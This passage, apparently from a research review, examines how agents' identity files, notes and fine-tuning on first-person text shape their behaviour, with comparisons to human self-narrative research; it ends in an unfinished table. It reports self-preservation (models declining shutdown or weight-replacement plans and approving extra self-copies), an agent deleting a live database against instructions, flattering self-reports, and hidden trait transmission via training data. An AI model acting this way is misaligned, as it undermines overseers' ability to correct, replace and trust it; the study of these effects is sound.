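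The leftover shift may only show that adding text to the context window changes the answers. Short technical answers, for instance, may have encouraged short replies. GPT-4o mini's replies averaged 1,580 characters under the original file with no memories, and 575 after the original file was restored with the memories still in place. Tallam acknowledges that the test can't separate these explanations and plans a larger one that also clears the memories.

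The practical lesson from the first test holds under either explanation. If a developer deletes "I value speed over checking" from the coding agent's identity file but leaves ten notes about clients who praised fast work, the agent may keep skipping the slow tests.

### What would count as the agent's own story

An agent's story would have to hold together over time. Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, proposes five conditions that a system should meet to remain the same partner in conversation:

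1. It remembers what matters and when it happened.
2. It keeps its goals under pressure.
3. It notices its own errors and makes the corrections last.
4. It keeps a recognisable voice and stable views.
5. It stays within its role.

A system must satisfy all five together. For example, if a user mentions a food allergy in the first session, the system should account for it when planning a meal in the fifth, without a reminder.

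The test is only a proposal. Natangelo, an oncologist in Milan, leaves the tasks, scoring method and pass mark to later researchers. He supports the proposal with examples of failure, such as a coding agent at the company Replit that deleted a live database in 2025 after its user had repeatedly forbidden changes. He reads this as a failure to keep a goal, but a simple failure to follow instructions would look the same. He also argues for a stronger claim, that larger models with longer context windows can't solve the problem without a different architecture, but he offers no measurements to support it.

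Meeting all five conditions also wouldn't show that an agent's story was true. The coding agent could keep the same goal, voice and role for a year while relying on a note that misread one client's compliment. A person who is Episodic in Strawson's sense might meet the conditions and still have no life story. The proposal seems better suited to measuring reliability than narrative identity.

He and Yu (2026), in *The Situated Identity Test*, ask instead whether an agent's account of its past matches its recorded history. They imagine two versions of a software engineer called Mara, with the same age, home state, job and personality. One built robots in Seattle and has never been to Asia, while the other spent three years in Kyoto. An agent that has only the shared profile can't tell which life is its own. If someone asks about its favourite tea shop in Kyoto, it may well invent one for the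 Mara who has never been there.

An agent that has only a profile must respond in the same way to every life that fits it. If *m* lives fit the profile and a question has a different right answer for each, a response can be right for only one of them, so average accuracy can't exceed 1/*m*, or 50% for two lives. In a pilot with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 that used only two pairs of lives, agents with only the profile scored 0% at telling the lives apart, and agents with the recorded history scored between 87.5% and 100%.

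An identity file that says "I am careful and I value honesty" fits many different pasts. A life story, even a distorted one, is about particular events, so an agent needs a record of those events before it can have one.

### A story about the past or an instruction for the next job

People use a life story to interpret a life they remember. A programmer who concludes "I'm someone who rushes" has explained her last few projects, but she may still work slowly tomorrow. In agents like those in *MicroVerse*, the harness gives the model the file before every action, and the model treats it much like other instructions. Tallam compares such a file to a constitution because editing it can change behaviour immediately, whereas a person can announce a new self and carry on as before. The comparison goes a little too far, since models don't always follow their instructions, and the character they got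 from training can return them to their earlier behaviour.

A colleague can also remind the programmer of a project she took great care over, but an agent's file and notes may agree with each other because they all come from the same misunderstanding.

A person's life story also changes slowly because other people have to accept the new version. Friends may not believe a man who says he has reformed after one sober weekend. An agent can rewrite its notes file between two jobs without anyone reading the change.

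Losing the story also has different consequences for a person and an agent. Strawson claims to have no life story, but he has decades of memories, habits and friendships. An agent with its notes deleted is not Episodic in his sense, because it doesn't know that there were earlier sessions. It has only what it learned in training, including any view of itself that it acquired then.

An agent could still have something close to a life story if the harness kept its logs and let it write an account that later sessions could check against them. The coding agent might write: "I rushed two payroll jobs because clients praised fast work. The totals were wrong in March, and since then I have run the slow tests." This account has a sequence, a cause and a redemption, and anyone with the logs can check whether it is true.

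The rule "run the slow tests" might have the same effect on the next payroll job without a story around it. Researchers can test this in agents because, unlike with people, they can assign the stories at random. They could write a redemption story, a contamination story and a plain list about the same jobs, attach the same rule to each, and give each version to many copies of the agent. The useful measure would again be how carefully the copies do unrelated work that the rule doesn't mention. If copies given the redemption story did that work more carefully than copies given the list, the plot would have influenced them beyond the rule.

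## Does training a model on first-person text instil the attitude behind it?

If someone deletes a redemption story from an agent's notes, the next session starts without it, but people's views can outlast the text that changed them. For example, Stanford students who wrote to younger pupils that intelligence grows with effort still believed it more strongly weeks later.

The nearest equivalent in a language model is a change to its weights. Suppose a developer trains the next version of the coding agent on a year of its notes and then throws the notes away. Developers usually do this by fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model's weights to make a set of example texts more probable. The new version might only learn to write similar notes, or it might also skip the slow tests more often.

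### Reactions that rarely name the belief

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, using a theory from psychotherapy. The psychiatrist Aaron Beck, whose ideas underlie cognitive behavioural therapy, held that core beliefs about ourselves shape how we react to events. Someone who believes they are incapable might miss a bus and think "I can't even manage a timetable." On Beck's theory, the same belief also affects what they remember, how they explain what went wrong and whether they try again. If a model picks up the belief from training on such passing thoughts alone, those other responses should change too.

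Wu and colleagues used three pairs of opposite beliefs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote about 343 short first-person reactions to the same everyday events. At most 1.2% of these contained a word that named the belief. They then fine-tuned ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 1.7 billion to 70 billion weights. For each belief they trained a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the unchanged model.

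Wu and colleagues tested the models on a questionnaire written by clinicians, in which each situation comes with six possible replies, one for each belief. Sixty of its 96 questions were about things that the training examples had not asked for, such as how the person would cope with the event or explain it. The researchers counted the reply to which a model gave the highest probability as its choice. Before training, the models chose the reply for a given belief 16.7% of the time on average. Training raised the share for the trained belief by 14 to 24 percentage points in all ten models.

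General gloom or cheerfulness explains only part of this. A model that had only become gloomy would have chosen the three negative beliefs about equally often, so the belief it was trained on would have made up 33% of its negative choices. The actual share, across negative and positive beliefs, was 46% to 52%. Models trained on "unlovable" were the exception. They moved further towards "worthless" (13.7 points) than towards "unlovable" (9.5), and clinicians often confused these two beliefs as well.

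The beliefs also changed what models did on unrelated tasks. Wu and colleagues gave them factual multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" as an extra option. On questions that both versions of a model answered correctly without that option, the version trained to think itself incapable was 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to choose it as the version trained to think itself capable. In Qwen3-8B, the probabilities were 20.3% for the incapable version and 3.6% for the capable one. Copying the training text can't easily explain this, because only 4 of the 343 training replies that expressed incapability contained the phrase "I don't know". In another task, models trained to think themselves worthless were 7 to 15 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own, such as rest, than models trained to think themselves worthy.

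Wu and colleagues had predicted both effects, and both appeared in all five sets of adapters they tested. The unlovable and lovable versions showed no clear difference. The effects also partly persisted when the role changed. During training, the models were instructed to be an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. When they were instead instructed to be a helpful assistant, or given no instruction, they kept 44% to 88% of the shift on the questionnaire.

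The models may, however, have acquired something cruder than a belief. Wu and colleagues also measured how probable each reply was after the bare request "Say something." When they subtracted this, the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell from more than 20 points to 6.1, and the remaining shift hardly favoured the trained belief over others with the same outlook. Much of the questionnaire result may therefore reflect a general readiness to say such things. In Beck's theory, a belief about competence should matter most when competence is at stake, but the models did not show that pattern.

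### A prompt can have much the same effect

Wu and colleagues also put the beliefs into prompts for models that had not been trained on them. Some prompts stated the belief in one sentence, some described a character who held it, and some added examples of the reactions. Prompts reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. The table gives the percentage-point difference between the negative and the positive belief on two of the tasks, using the most effective of three prompts.

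| Model | Stating a need, training | Stating a need, prompt | "I don't know", training | "I don't know", prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −12.6 | −15.1 | +6.8 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | −15.3 | −17.3 | +15.8 | +2.2 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | −6.9 | −17.8 | +11.9 | +13.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −15.0 | −22.4 | +4.8 | +8.5 |

The prompt had the larger effect in six of the eight comparisons, although using the best of three prompts biases the result in its favour. The character description also named some of the patterns on the questionnaire, so the comparison did not test whether reading the reactions alone spreads the belief. But an identity file is also a description of this kind. An agent that reads "I doubt my own work" in every session may behave much like one trained on a thousand doubtful remarks, except that its owner can delete the line.

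### What the word "I" refers to

The reactions in that experiment expressed an attitude without naming it. In Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, the training text was meant to contain no attitude at all. They fine-tuned five open-weight models on 1,200 short question-and-answer exchanges about what the model is. Each model had five versions, trained to identify with different things:

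- **Weights:** the model is its weight file and ends when no copy of those exact numbers exists.
- **Process:** it is this one running program and its context, and it ends when the program stops, even if someone saves the context.
- **Series:** it is its whole family of models and ends when none are left.
- **Goal:** it is its objective, whatever that may be, and ends when no system pursues it.
- **Preferences:** it is its stable preferences and ends when nothing has them.

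The text described what the model was and what would end it, but never described its ending as bad. Hao and Ho had another model, Claude Opus 5, check every exchange for preferences, intentions, value judgements and claims about consciousness.

They then asked each version to approve or decline a plan that would end one of the five things. For example, an operator might propose replacing the weights and deleting every copy of the old ones. The alternatives met the team's requirements equally well, so the task gave no reason to object. This table shows how often the models declined, in percent, averaged from the rates Hao and Ho list for each model.

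| Trained to identify with | Ending weights | Ending process | Ending series | Ending goal | Ending preferences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 53 | 29 | 39 | 69 | 97 | 57 |
| Weights | **71** | 11 | 52 | 52 | 74 | 52 |
| Process | 59 | **62** | 72 | 85 | 90 | 73 |
| Series | 5 | 3 | **82** | 33 | 41 | 33 |
| Goal | 11 | 4 | 38 | **69** | 64 | 37 |
| Preferences | 23 | 9 | 71 | 76 | **91** | 54 |

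Hao and Ho report that the trained versions refused to end their own selves more often than the untrained models did, by 45, 52, 27, 8 and 24 points. The averages in the table give changes of 18, 32, 43, 0 and −6 points. The reported figures are closer to the gaps between each version and the other four trained versions, which are 47, 55, 24, 8 and 24 points. By either measure, the weights, process and series versions became more protective of what they had learned to call themselves. The untrained models already declined 97% of plans to replace their preferences, so that rate had almost no room to rise. One of the five models, gpt-oss, mostly refused to answer before training, so its starting rates are based on few answers.

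Resistance mostly shifted from one thing to another. Of the 20 refusal rates for things a version did not identify with, 14 fell. The series version became 26 to 56 percentage points less likely to object to losing anything else, and its average refusal rate fell from 57% to 33%. The process version's average rose instead, to 73%, possibly because it also treated several of the other plans as threats to the running program.

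The models also seem to have used the definitions, not just repeated them. Hao and Ho proposed shutting down a deployment, deleting its weights and giving its work to a replacement. The weights version approved 74% of the time if the replacement was an exact copy, and 18% if it came from an unrelated series. The untrained models approved 47% and 58% of the time, respectively. This fits the weights definition, under which a model hasn't ended if a copy of its weights exists elsewhere.

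Four of the versions also approved making an extra copy of themselves in 42% to 53% of cases, compared with 15% for the untrained models, even though the copy did not help with the task. These figures are averages across models, and Gemma moved in the opposite direction, from 69% approval before training to at most 12% afterwards. All of these answers were choices between options in imagined situations, and the models could not act on them. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once.

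The training text contained no wish to continue, so the models' wish must have come from elsewhere. Human writing often describes people who don't want to die, and a model that learns "I end when my weights are gone" can connect this with what it has read about endings. Fine-tuning therefore probably extended an existing attitude to the loss of the model's own weights, whereas the reactions in the experiment by Wu and colleagues themselves expressed an attitude.

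### When the text is the agent's own

Neither study used an agent's notes. GPT-4o wrote the reactions, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers about identity, although each model wrote the reasoning that led up to them. No published study seems to have trained a model on notes from its own work and then measured its values.

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) comes nearest to testing this. The researchers first used a list of human-written traits to train three small models to imitate characters, such as a sarcastic or a loving assistant. Each model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character, including encyclopedia-style biographies of itself, and held 2,000 conversations with itself. Training on this material made the characters more stable.

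Maiya and colleagues tested the effect of training on self-written material by placing an ordinary reply from the original model in the conversation and then asking for another. A classifier trained to recognise the characters scored how well the next reply fitted, with 1 as a perfect score. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.79 without the self-written material and 0.95 with it. But the characters came from the developers, and the study did not compare the model's reflections with similar ones written by another model. The gain may only show that more training on a character strengthens it.

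Other methods put a model's own output into its weights to improve its skills. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a model draws lessons from its past solutions and learns to apply them without rereading them. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model writes its own training examples. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that a model with 27 billion weights edited them directly and became 6.6 points more accurate on 490 new problems. The tests covered areas such as mathematics, games and factual knowledge. A lesson such as "check the units first" resembles a note, but nobody tested whether learning it changed the models' attitudes.

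### Why a model's own text might teach it less

Fine-tuning changes a model most when the text is something it would not have written. Suppose *p*_θ(*x*) is the probability that a model with weights θ writes the text *x*. Training on *x* pushes the weights in the direction that raises log *p*_θ(*x*). If the training texts are a fair sample of what the model would write anyway, the average push is

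Σₓ *p*_θ(*x*) ∇ log *p*_θ(*x*) = Σₓ ∇ *p*_θ(*x*) = ∇ Σₓ *p*_θ(*x*) = ∇ 1 = 0

On average, a model learns nothing from training on typical samples of its own writing. Each sample pushes the model to make that text more likely, but the probabilities of all possible texts always add up to 1, so the pushes cancel out when averaged over everything the model could write.

Training a model on answers to harmless questions is known to make it more willing to fulfil dangerous requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on such answers. Its willingness rose substantially when people had written the answers, but far less when the model had written its own answers to the same questions.

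Real samples are finite, so the pushes never cancel exactly. *RAG Collapse* (2026) compares this to rolling a fair die ten times, never getting a 2, and then reweighting the die to match, so that it can no longer roll a 2. A model trained for many rounds on its own output can drift and lose variety in the same way.

### Why it might teach it more

An agent's notes are not a fair sample of what it would write across all its jobs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coding agent writes "I value speed over checking" after 20% of jobs in which the client praises speed and 1% of other jobs. If the developer trains on the notes together with the praise, the new version learns little. If the developer keeps only the notes from the praised jobs and drops the praise, training pushes the new version towards writing the sentence 20% of the time, with or without the praise. Context distillation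 uses the same mechanism to train a model to behave without a text as it did with the text.

A model's own text may also carry preferences that no reader would notice. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) had small models with a preference for a particular animal write sequences of numbers, then trained other models on the numbers. When both models started as the same model, the one trained on the numbers acquired more of the preference than any model in the control group in 97% of runs. When they differed in their starting weights and in the order of their training data, this happened in 19% of runs, and the typical gain was much smaller. So a payroll note that doesn't mention speed might pass on a preference for speed to the agent's next version. But a favourite animal is a far simpler trait than a way of working, and these models had only 160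 million weights.

The format of the text also affects how far the belief spreads. Wu and colleagues presented the same GPT-4o sentences in four ways. In Llama-3.1-8B, the belief spread by 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies in a conversation, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam, 13.8 when they were entries in the model's own thought record, and 11.2 when they were examples on a worksheet. The order was the same in two other models. The thought record is the closest of these formats to a notes file, so training on notes as documents may have a weaker effect than turning them into replies first.

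A model's own text can also be false about the model. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that a model asked for a diary entry "as yourself" described a human life in 24 of 25 attempts, with riverside walks and birdsong. Training on those diaries would teach a model about a life it never had. Training on accurate self-descriptions may also change a model. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), training models to predict their own behaviour also changed that behaviour.

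### Compared with internalisation in people

Psychologists call it internalisation when a person adopts an outside attitude as their own. Both experiments match this only in outcome, which is the weakest grade of similarity. The models showed an attitude in situations that the training text had not covered, when the text was no longer in their context.

There is less evidence on whether the same conditions matter for models. The model's own replies spread the belief more than Sam's thoughts did, much as Janis and King's speakers changed their opinions more than their listeners did. But the first-person thought record spread it less than Sam's thoughts did, so the format may matter more than whose thoughts they are. In people, it also matters why someone said something and whether they trusted the listener, and neither study varied anything comparable. Fine-tuning makes a sentence more probable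 whether or not the model would have agreed with it.

A developer could test one such condition by repeating the double-pay comparison with training instead of reading. They would train one copy of the coding agent on notes that mention the money and another on notes that don't.

The models also fit Beck's theory more neatly than people did. When Wu and colleagues gave a shorter version of the questionnaire to 515 Chinese adults, those who chose "incapable" for one kind of question were hardly more likely to choose it for another kind than to choose a different negative belief. The models' answers separated the negative beliefs more clearly, perhaps because each model had learned only one, from text GPT-4o wrote to express it. As with GPT-4o and cognitive dissonance, the models' close fit to a theory is weak evidence that they resemble people.

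Wu and colleagues found the direction in which training had changed a model's internal activity and added that change to an untrained copy. In the best cases, this produced 30% to 60% of the shift that training had produced, so the different responses seem to share a source within the model. The experiment can't establish whether a person's reactions share a source in the same way.

A person can argue with an internalised belief, and new experience can weaken it. Wu and colleagues did not test how their models responded to contrary evidence, and Hao and Ho did not test whether their effects survived further training. If the developer keeps the adapter separate, removing it restores the original model exactly. Once the developer has merged it into the weights, a tester would have to look for the preference in unrelated work, as Wu and colleagues did when they examined answers to factual questions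 for signs of a belief about competence.

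## Where does the comparison between people and note-reading agents break down?

A model can express a belief it absorbed in training with no text in view, as a person can. But most agents have fixed weights and depend on notes. This differs from human memory in several ways, and each difference makes some findings about people less useful for predicting what an agent will do.

### When only the note survives

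People remember things they never wrote down, and those memories can contradict what they said. This is presumably why the students who exaggerated their descriptions of Michael for fun could still recall the essay without the slant, and why people in the Lund experiments corrected about half of the false ratings. An agent that reads "I value speed over checking" in its notes a week later has no such memory. The findings about trusted listeners therefore apply poorly to agents, and an agent is less likely than a person to notice that someone has altered the sentence.

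A harness can make up for this by keeping the original log beside the notes. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a design, called SSGM (Stability and Safety-Governed Memory). The agent can rewrite its notes, but the system can only add to the log. From time to time, the system corrects the notes against the log. In the paper's example of how notes drift, a user says they like mild spicy food. After several rewrites, the note says the user loves very spicy food, and the agent suggests ghost pepper wings.

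If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, the notes may be off by as much as *T* × ε after *T* rewrites. Correcting them after every *N* rewrites limits the error to about *N* × ε, plus whatever error the correction leaves behind. An agent that condensed its notes every week and corrected them every four weeks would end the year with an error of about 4ε at most, instead of 52ε.

The argument depends on the correction working. A language model would probably have to do the correcting, and it might label the same ambiguous log "efficient" again. Lam and colleagues have not tested this experimentally. Their design also checks each new note against a protected set of core facts and rejects any that contradict them. If those facts described the agent as careful, the system would reject "I value speed over checking". But they acknowledge that strict checks could also stop an agent from accepting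 real changes, such as a user's new address.

An agent with a reliable log would have one advantage over a person, because log entries do not change over time as human memories do.

### Character without memories

Some of what people know about themselves does not depend on remembering particular events. Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom (1996), in *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient*, tested W.J., an 18-year-old student who had lost her memory of the previous six or seven months, including her whole first term at college, after a fall. When given 24 cue words and asked to recall a personal event from the last six months for each, she recalled none, while women without memory loss recalled one for 96% of the cues.

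W.J. also rated how well 80 adjectives, such as "sociable" and "undependable", described her at college. She rated herself again four weeks later, when her memories had returned, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74, compared with 0.78 for two women without memory loss. Her own ratings correlated with her boyfriend's ratings of her at 0.65, the same as for the other women and their partners. She was not simply describing herself as she had been at school, because her ratings of herself at school correlated at only 0.53 with her later ratings of herself at college.

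Other patients show the same pattern. Endel Tulving studied K.C., whose motorcycle accident permanently erased all his memories of personal events. K.C.'s ratings of his own character agreed with his earlier ones on 78% of traits and with his mother's on 73%. *Sameness and the self* reports that D.B., a 79-year-old who could not recall anything he had ever done, also rated himself reliably and much as his daughter saw him. One exception is S.G., who had lost old memories and was less certain than others about his own traits (Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues, 2023, *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory*).

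A model without its notes is in a similar position to a person without their memories, because it keeps the character it acquired in training. Menon (2026) argues in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* that an agent loses its identity entirely if someone deletes its memory store, whereas people can fall back on skills, emotional ties and other people. That may be true of the particular agent a user has got to know. But a coding agent would still work in a characteristic way, because its weights would be the same.

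*Who Are You?* followed seven people with severe anterograde amnesia for a year. Their ratings of their own personality stayed stable but differed from their caregivers' ratings. The difference shrank when the caregivers rated what the patients had been like before the brain injury, so the patients still seemed to see themselves as they had been then.

According to *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge*, the patient K.C. could largely update his view of himself. K.R. could not; she had Alzheimer's disease and had trouble learning new general facts as well as remembering events. A model with fixed weights is more like K.R., because any view of itself that it acquired in training stays the same, and only notes can bring the model up to date.

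Research on lasting change is therefore a poor guide to agents. The Stanford students kept their new belief about intelligence for weeks with no text in front of them, but an agent would go back to its trained character as soon as its harness failed to load the note.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes how Paul, a personal assistant running on Claude Opus 4.5, began to refer to "Paul" as somebody else. The harness had put Paul's description into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, but only on the first turn. On later turns, the model still received the conversation but not the description.

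Fraile Navarro reproduced the failure in test sessions that began with one to 15 heartbeats, the scheduled checks that the harness sends when no person is present. The agent then received an ordinary greeting from a user.

- When the harness supplied the description on every turn, none of 20 sessions went wrong.
- When it supplied the description only on the first turn, 37 of 40 went wrong. The agent treated Paul as a third party, for example, or denied that it could reach the user.
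- When a conversation with a person that was rich in Paul's character replaced the heartbeats, the agent did not treat Paul as a third party in any of 20 sessions, although the description was missing.

Some of the agents that had gone wrong seemed to recover after the user contradicted them. But when asked who was talking, only one of 18 spoke as Paul, and most of the rest called themselves Claude. All 17 agents that had kept the description throughout spoke as Paul.

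The experiment used one model and one harness, and the heartbeats differed from the human conversation in content as well as sender. Even so, a record of having been Paul was often not enough to keep the agent speaking as Paul. An identity file may have to be in the right place on every turn to keep an agent from reverting to its trained character. Narrative identity research has no equivalent, because people do not need to be given their life story each time they speak.

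### Notes that change hands

Many of the effects in the human experiments faded within a week, but a note's wording stays the same however often an agent reads it. Its effect could therefore remain at full strength until someone removes the note, so the human results are a poor guide to how long effects last in agents.

Someone can also copy one agent's notes into another. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, ran worlds of 50 agents that talked to one another on simulated social platforms. Each agent had a fixed persona and wrote its own memories. In one world the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They later copied its memories into twenty ordinary agents, which kept their own personas, and gave those twenty agents personality tests.

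The scores of agents given the authoritarian agent's memories moved about 60% of the way towards that agent's scores. Swapping only the personas had a slightly smaller effect. The two shifts add up to more than 100%, probably because the persona had already influenced the memories the agent wrote. In a running world, an agent restarted with another agent's memories and conversation behaved like the other agent from its next turn. But all the copied memories came from one extreme character, and a milder character's memories might have had less effect.

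In human experiments on self-persuasion, it matters especially that people produce the arguments themselves. A person who reads a stranger's diary does not move 60% of the way towards the stranger. If an agent can move that far towards the writer of notes it did not write, then producing the arguments oneself looks much less important for agents.

The same notes can also affect two models differently. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models the same two texts. One described an assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable, and the other recorded three occasions when it had resisted pressure to cut corners. The models then chose what to do in scenarios from 12 regulated fields, often with someone pressing them to break a rule. The study included 5,760 runs, some of them without the texts.

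The texts raised Gemma's rate of following the rules by 5.8 percentage points, from about 91% to 97%. They made no clear difference to DeepSeek (+1.2 points) or GLM (−0.2). Telling the models that their values were the same but their "backend infrastructure" had changed also made no clear difference. Kang and colleagues describe an experiment by Goyal and Ray in which the usefulness of notes in compressed everyday language rose or fell by 9 to 13 points when a different model read them, while notes in a fixed format transferred reliably.

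Research on diaries and life stories takes for granted that a diary's writer and its later reader are the same person. The coding agent's owner, however, may replace the model and keep the notes. The new model would then read "I value speed over checking" under the heading "you wrote this", though another model wrote it, and the sentence's effect would depend on how readily the new model follows such notes. Anyone with access to the files could also edit or delete the sentence, though Tallam's test suggests that other notes could preserve some of its effect.

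### No agreed counterpart to discomfort

Dissonance theory relies on an unpleasant feeling, and the pill experiments make sense only if the students felt it. Researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a model has anything similar, and a model that reports feeling torn about an essay may only be writing what a person would say. This weakens dissonance research as a guide to agents more than it weakens self-perception research.

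Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested a different effect that researchers often link to feelings. People are about 35 percentage points more likely to continue a failing project if they have already spent money on it. Bose gave OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B twelve versions of this kind of choice. The earlier spending made no difference in nine versions and changed the result by at most 1.9 percentage points in the other three.

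Bose suggests that the motives behind the human effect, such as pride and anticipated regret, may have no direct equivalent in a text-based test, but adds that behaviour alone can't establish this. The prompts also stated that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, so careful reading would be enough to explain the result.

Any discomfort would also have to last. Menon compares agents with Jimmie G., a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who forgot new events within minutes but went on having experiences throughout. On Menon's account, an agent starts afresh each time the harness calls the model, and nothing has experiences between calls. If the coding agent felt uneasy about a memo it wrote on Monday, the unease could affect its work on Thursday only through something it had written down.

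A model could still have an internal state that plays a similar role. Alisch and colleagues read the model's internal activity to measure the emotions their agents expressed, and the readings helped predict what an agent would do hours later. Researchers could similarly look for a signal of conflict while a model argues against its usual view, then suppress the signal and see whether the model's ratings still changed. This would be roughly equivalent to the pill experiment, and it would not depend on whether the model feels anything.

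### Models have read about the experiments

Unlike most people who take part in a psychology experiment, a language model may have read about it many times. Bose tried to measure how much this matters, using 41,904 trials that covered several classic effects. In half the trials, the prompt named the experiment, and in the other half it presented the same task as routine. Bose tested both kinds of prompt with the textbook version of the content and with a version that had invented details.

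One task was Solomon Asch's conformity test. Several people, secretly working with the experimenter, say that a line matches another line when it plainly doesn't, and about a third of participants go along with them. The table shows how strongly gpt-oss-120B displayed this effect and three others. The conformity figure is the share of answers that followed the group. The framing figure is how much more often the model preferred a safe option when the prompt described outcomes as gains rather than losses. For anchoring, 0 means an arbitrary number had no effect on an estimate, and 1 means the estimate followed it completely.

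| Effect | People | Textbook task, unnamed | Textbook task, named | Invented task, unnamed | Invented task, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Framing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Continuing a failing project | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The model conformed only when the prompt named the experiment. In some answers it identified the correct line, then chose the group's answer anyway. Two Llama models hardly conformed even when the prompt named the experiment. When Bose also told the larger Llama model to be warm and cooperative, it followed the group in 46% of textbook trials but only 4% of invented trials, which suggests that it was recalling the famous version.

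Anchoring worked differently. The model ignored the anchor number when it could already answer the question and copied it when the quantity was made up. Copying may even be sensible when the prompt contains no other information.

Naming the experiment may also work as an instruction. A model told it is in a replication of the Asch experiment could take this as a request to conform. Giving models a wrong name for the task would help to separate recognizing the experiment from obeying an implied request, but Bose did not do this. Only the conformity test used more than one model.

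These results make it harder to treat GPT-4o's choice effect as evidence about minds, but they do not show that textbooks caused it. Lehr's prompts followed the classic procedure without naming it, and under those conditions gpt-oss-120B did not conform at all. So a familiar layout may not be enough to make a model reproduce a famous result. Nobody seems to have run the essay experiment both with and without naming it in the prompt.

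### What models say about themselves

Researchers often measure an agent's values by asking it. *Strangers to Themselves* tested whether the answers describe the model that gives them. It used twelve models and nine evaluations of behaviour, such as how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects. The models predicted how often they would show each behaviour in different situations, and the researchers correlated the predictions with what the models did.

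| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The same, with the exact test questions in view | +0.24 |
| Its prediction about "capable AI agents in general", with the questions in view | +0.28 |
| Other models' average predictions about themselves, with the questions in view | +0.35 |
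| Other models' average behaviour | +0.53 |

The models seem to know in general how AI systems behave, but little about their own peculiarities. Asking them about themselves rather than about AI agents in general mostly made their answers more flattering. Their estimates for harmful behaviours, for example, were 0.15 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger models showed no more knowledge that was specific to themselves.

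The comparison with amnesia fails on self-knowledge. K.C., who had amnesia, could not remember any event in his life, but his account of his character mostly matched his mother's. A model's self-description seems to be much less specific to the individual, although the two kinds of study used different measures, so their numbers are not directly comparable. An identity file that an agent writes from scratch may therefore describe a typical AI assistant at its best, which is a weak basis for applying life-story research.

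One result fits Bem's theory rather well. A separate model, in the role of Bem's outside observer, received the record of how another model had behaved. It predicted that model's behaviour better (+0.28) than the model itself did from the same record (+0.19).

Stated values can also differ from actual choices. Gu, Wang and Han (2025, *Alignment Revisited*) asked models 23 general questions, each phrased ten ways, and then had them make related choices in concrete situations. They compared how often a model endorsed a principle with how often its choices followed it. The two rates differed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

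Part of this difference may arise because the general questions and the concrete cases don't always match. One general question is whether people put attractiveness before money when choosing a partner, but the test then has the model choose a partner as "Peter". The model's first answer was about people, so a different choice as Peter isn't a contradiction. Another general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but one of the concrete cases involves sacrificing two.

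The experiment by Kang and colleagues avoids this problem because the question and the choice concern the same rules. Before each scenario, the researchers asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Every model's stated commitment to the rules was at the top of the scale in every run, with or without the saved texts. The models that had the texts then broke the rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Because the stated commitment never varied, the researchers could not tell from it that the texts had helped Gemma and done little for the others.

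Gu and colleagues point out that asking for a principle and a choice in the same chat can make the choice fit the principle. An experiment on notes should therefore ask for each in a separate session.

### An experiment with eight cells

A single experiment could deal with most of these problems by varying who wrote a text, whether the writer had a choice, and whether the reader sees the original record. It could use the running example as its material.

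1. Two models from different companies do a payroll job with no notes loaded, and the researchers record how often they skip the slow tests. Suppose both do so on 10% of jobs. In separate sessions, the models also rate how much they value speed over checking.
2. Each model writes 75 memos arguing that clients should get faster delivery with fewer tests. Every memo ends with "I value speed over checking". The company and the wording are invented, so that the task has little in common with the famous essay experiments.
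3. A fresh session loads one memo. Its heading names the writer, which is either "you" or the other model, and states either that the writer was free to argue for either side or that the client required this one. In half the cells, the harness also loads the writer's job log, which shows that it ran the slow tests on nine of its last ten jobs.
4. The reader does the payroll job. In another fresh session with the same texts, it rates how much it values speed, and how much AI agents in general do.

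All 150 memos appear in each of the eight cells. In the four "you" cells, each memo goes back to the model that wrote it, and in the other four it goes to the other model. This cancels out differences in the memos' style and quality and in how easily each model is swayed. The design has 1,200 runs, each with one session for the job and one for the ratings.

The same memo appears under both versions of the heading, so some headings will be false about the choice. The experiment can still use them because the reader has only the text to go on.

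The table gives invented results for three possible explanations, as the percentage of jobs on which the agent skips the slow tests.

| Writer | Choice | Log | Context effect | Self-perception | Dissonance-like change |
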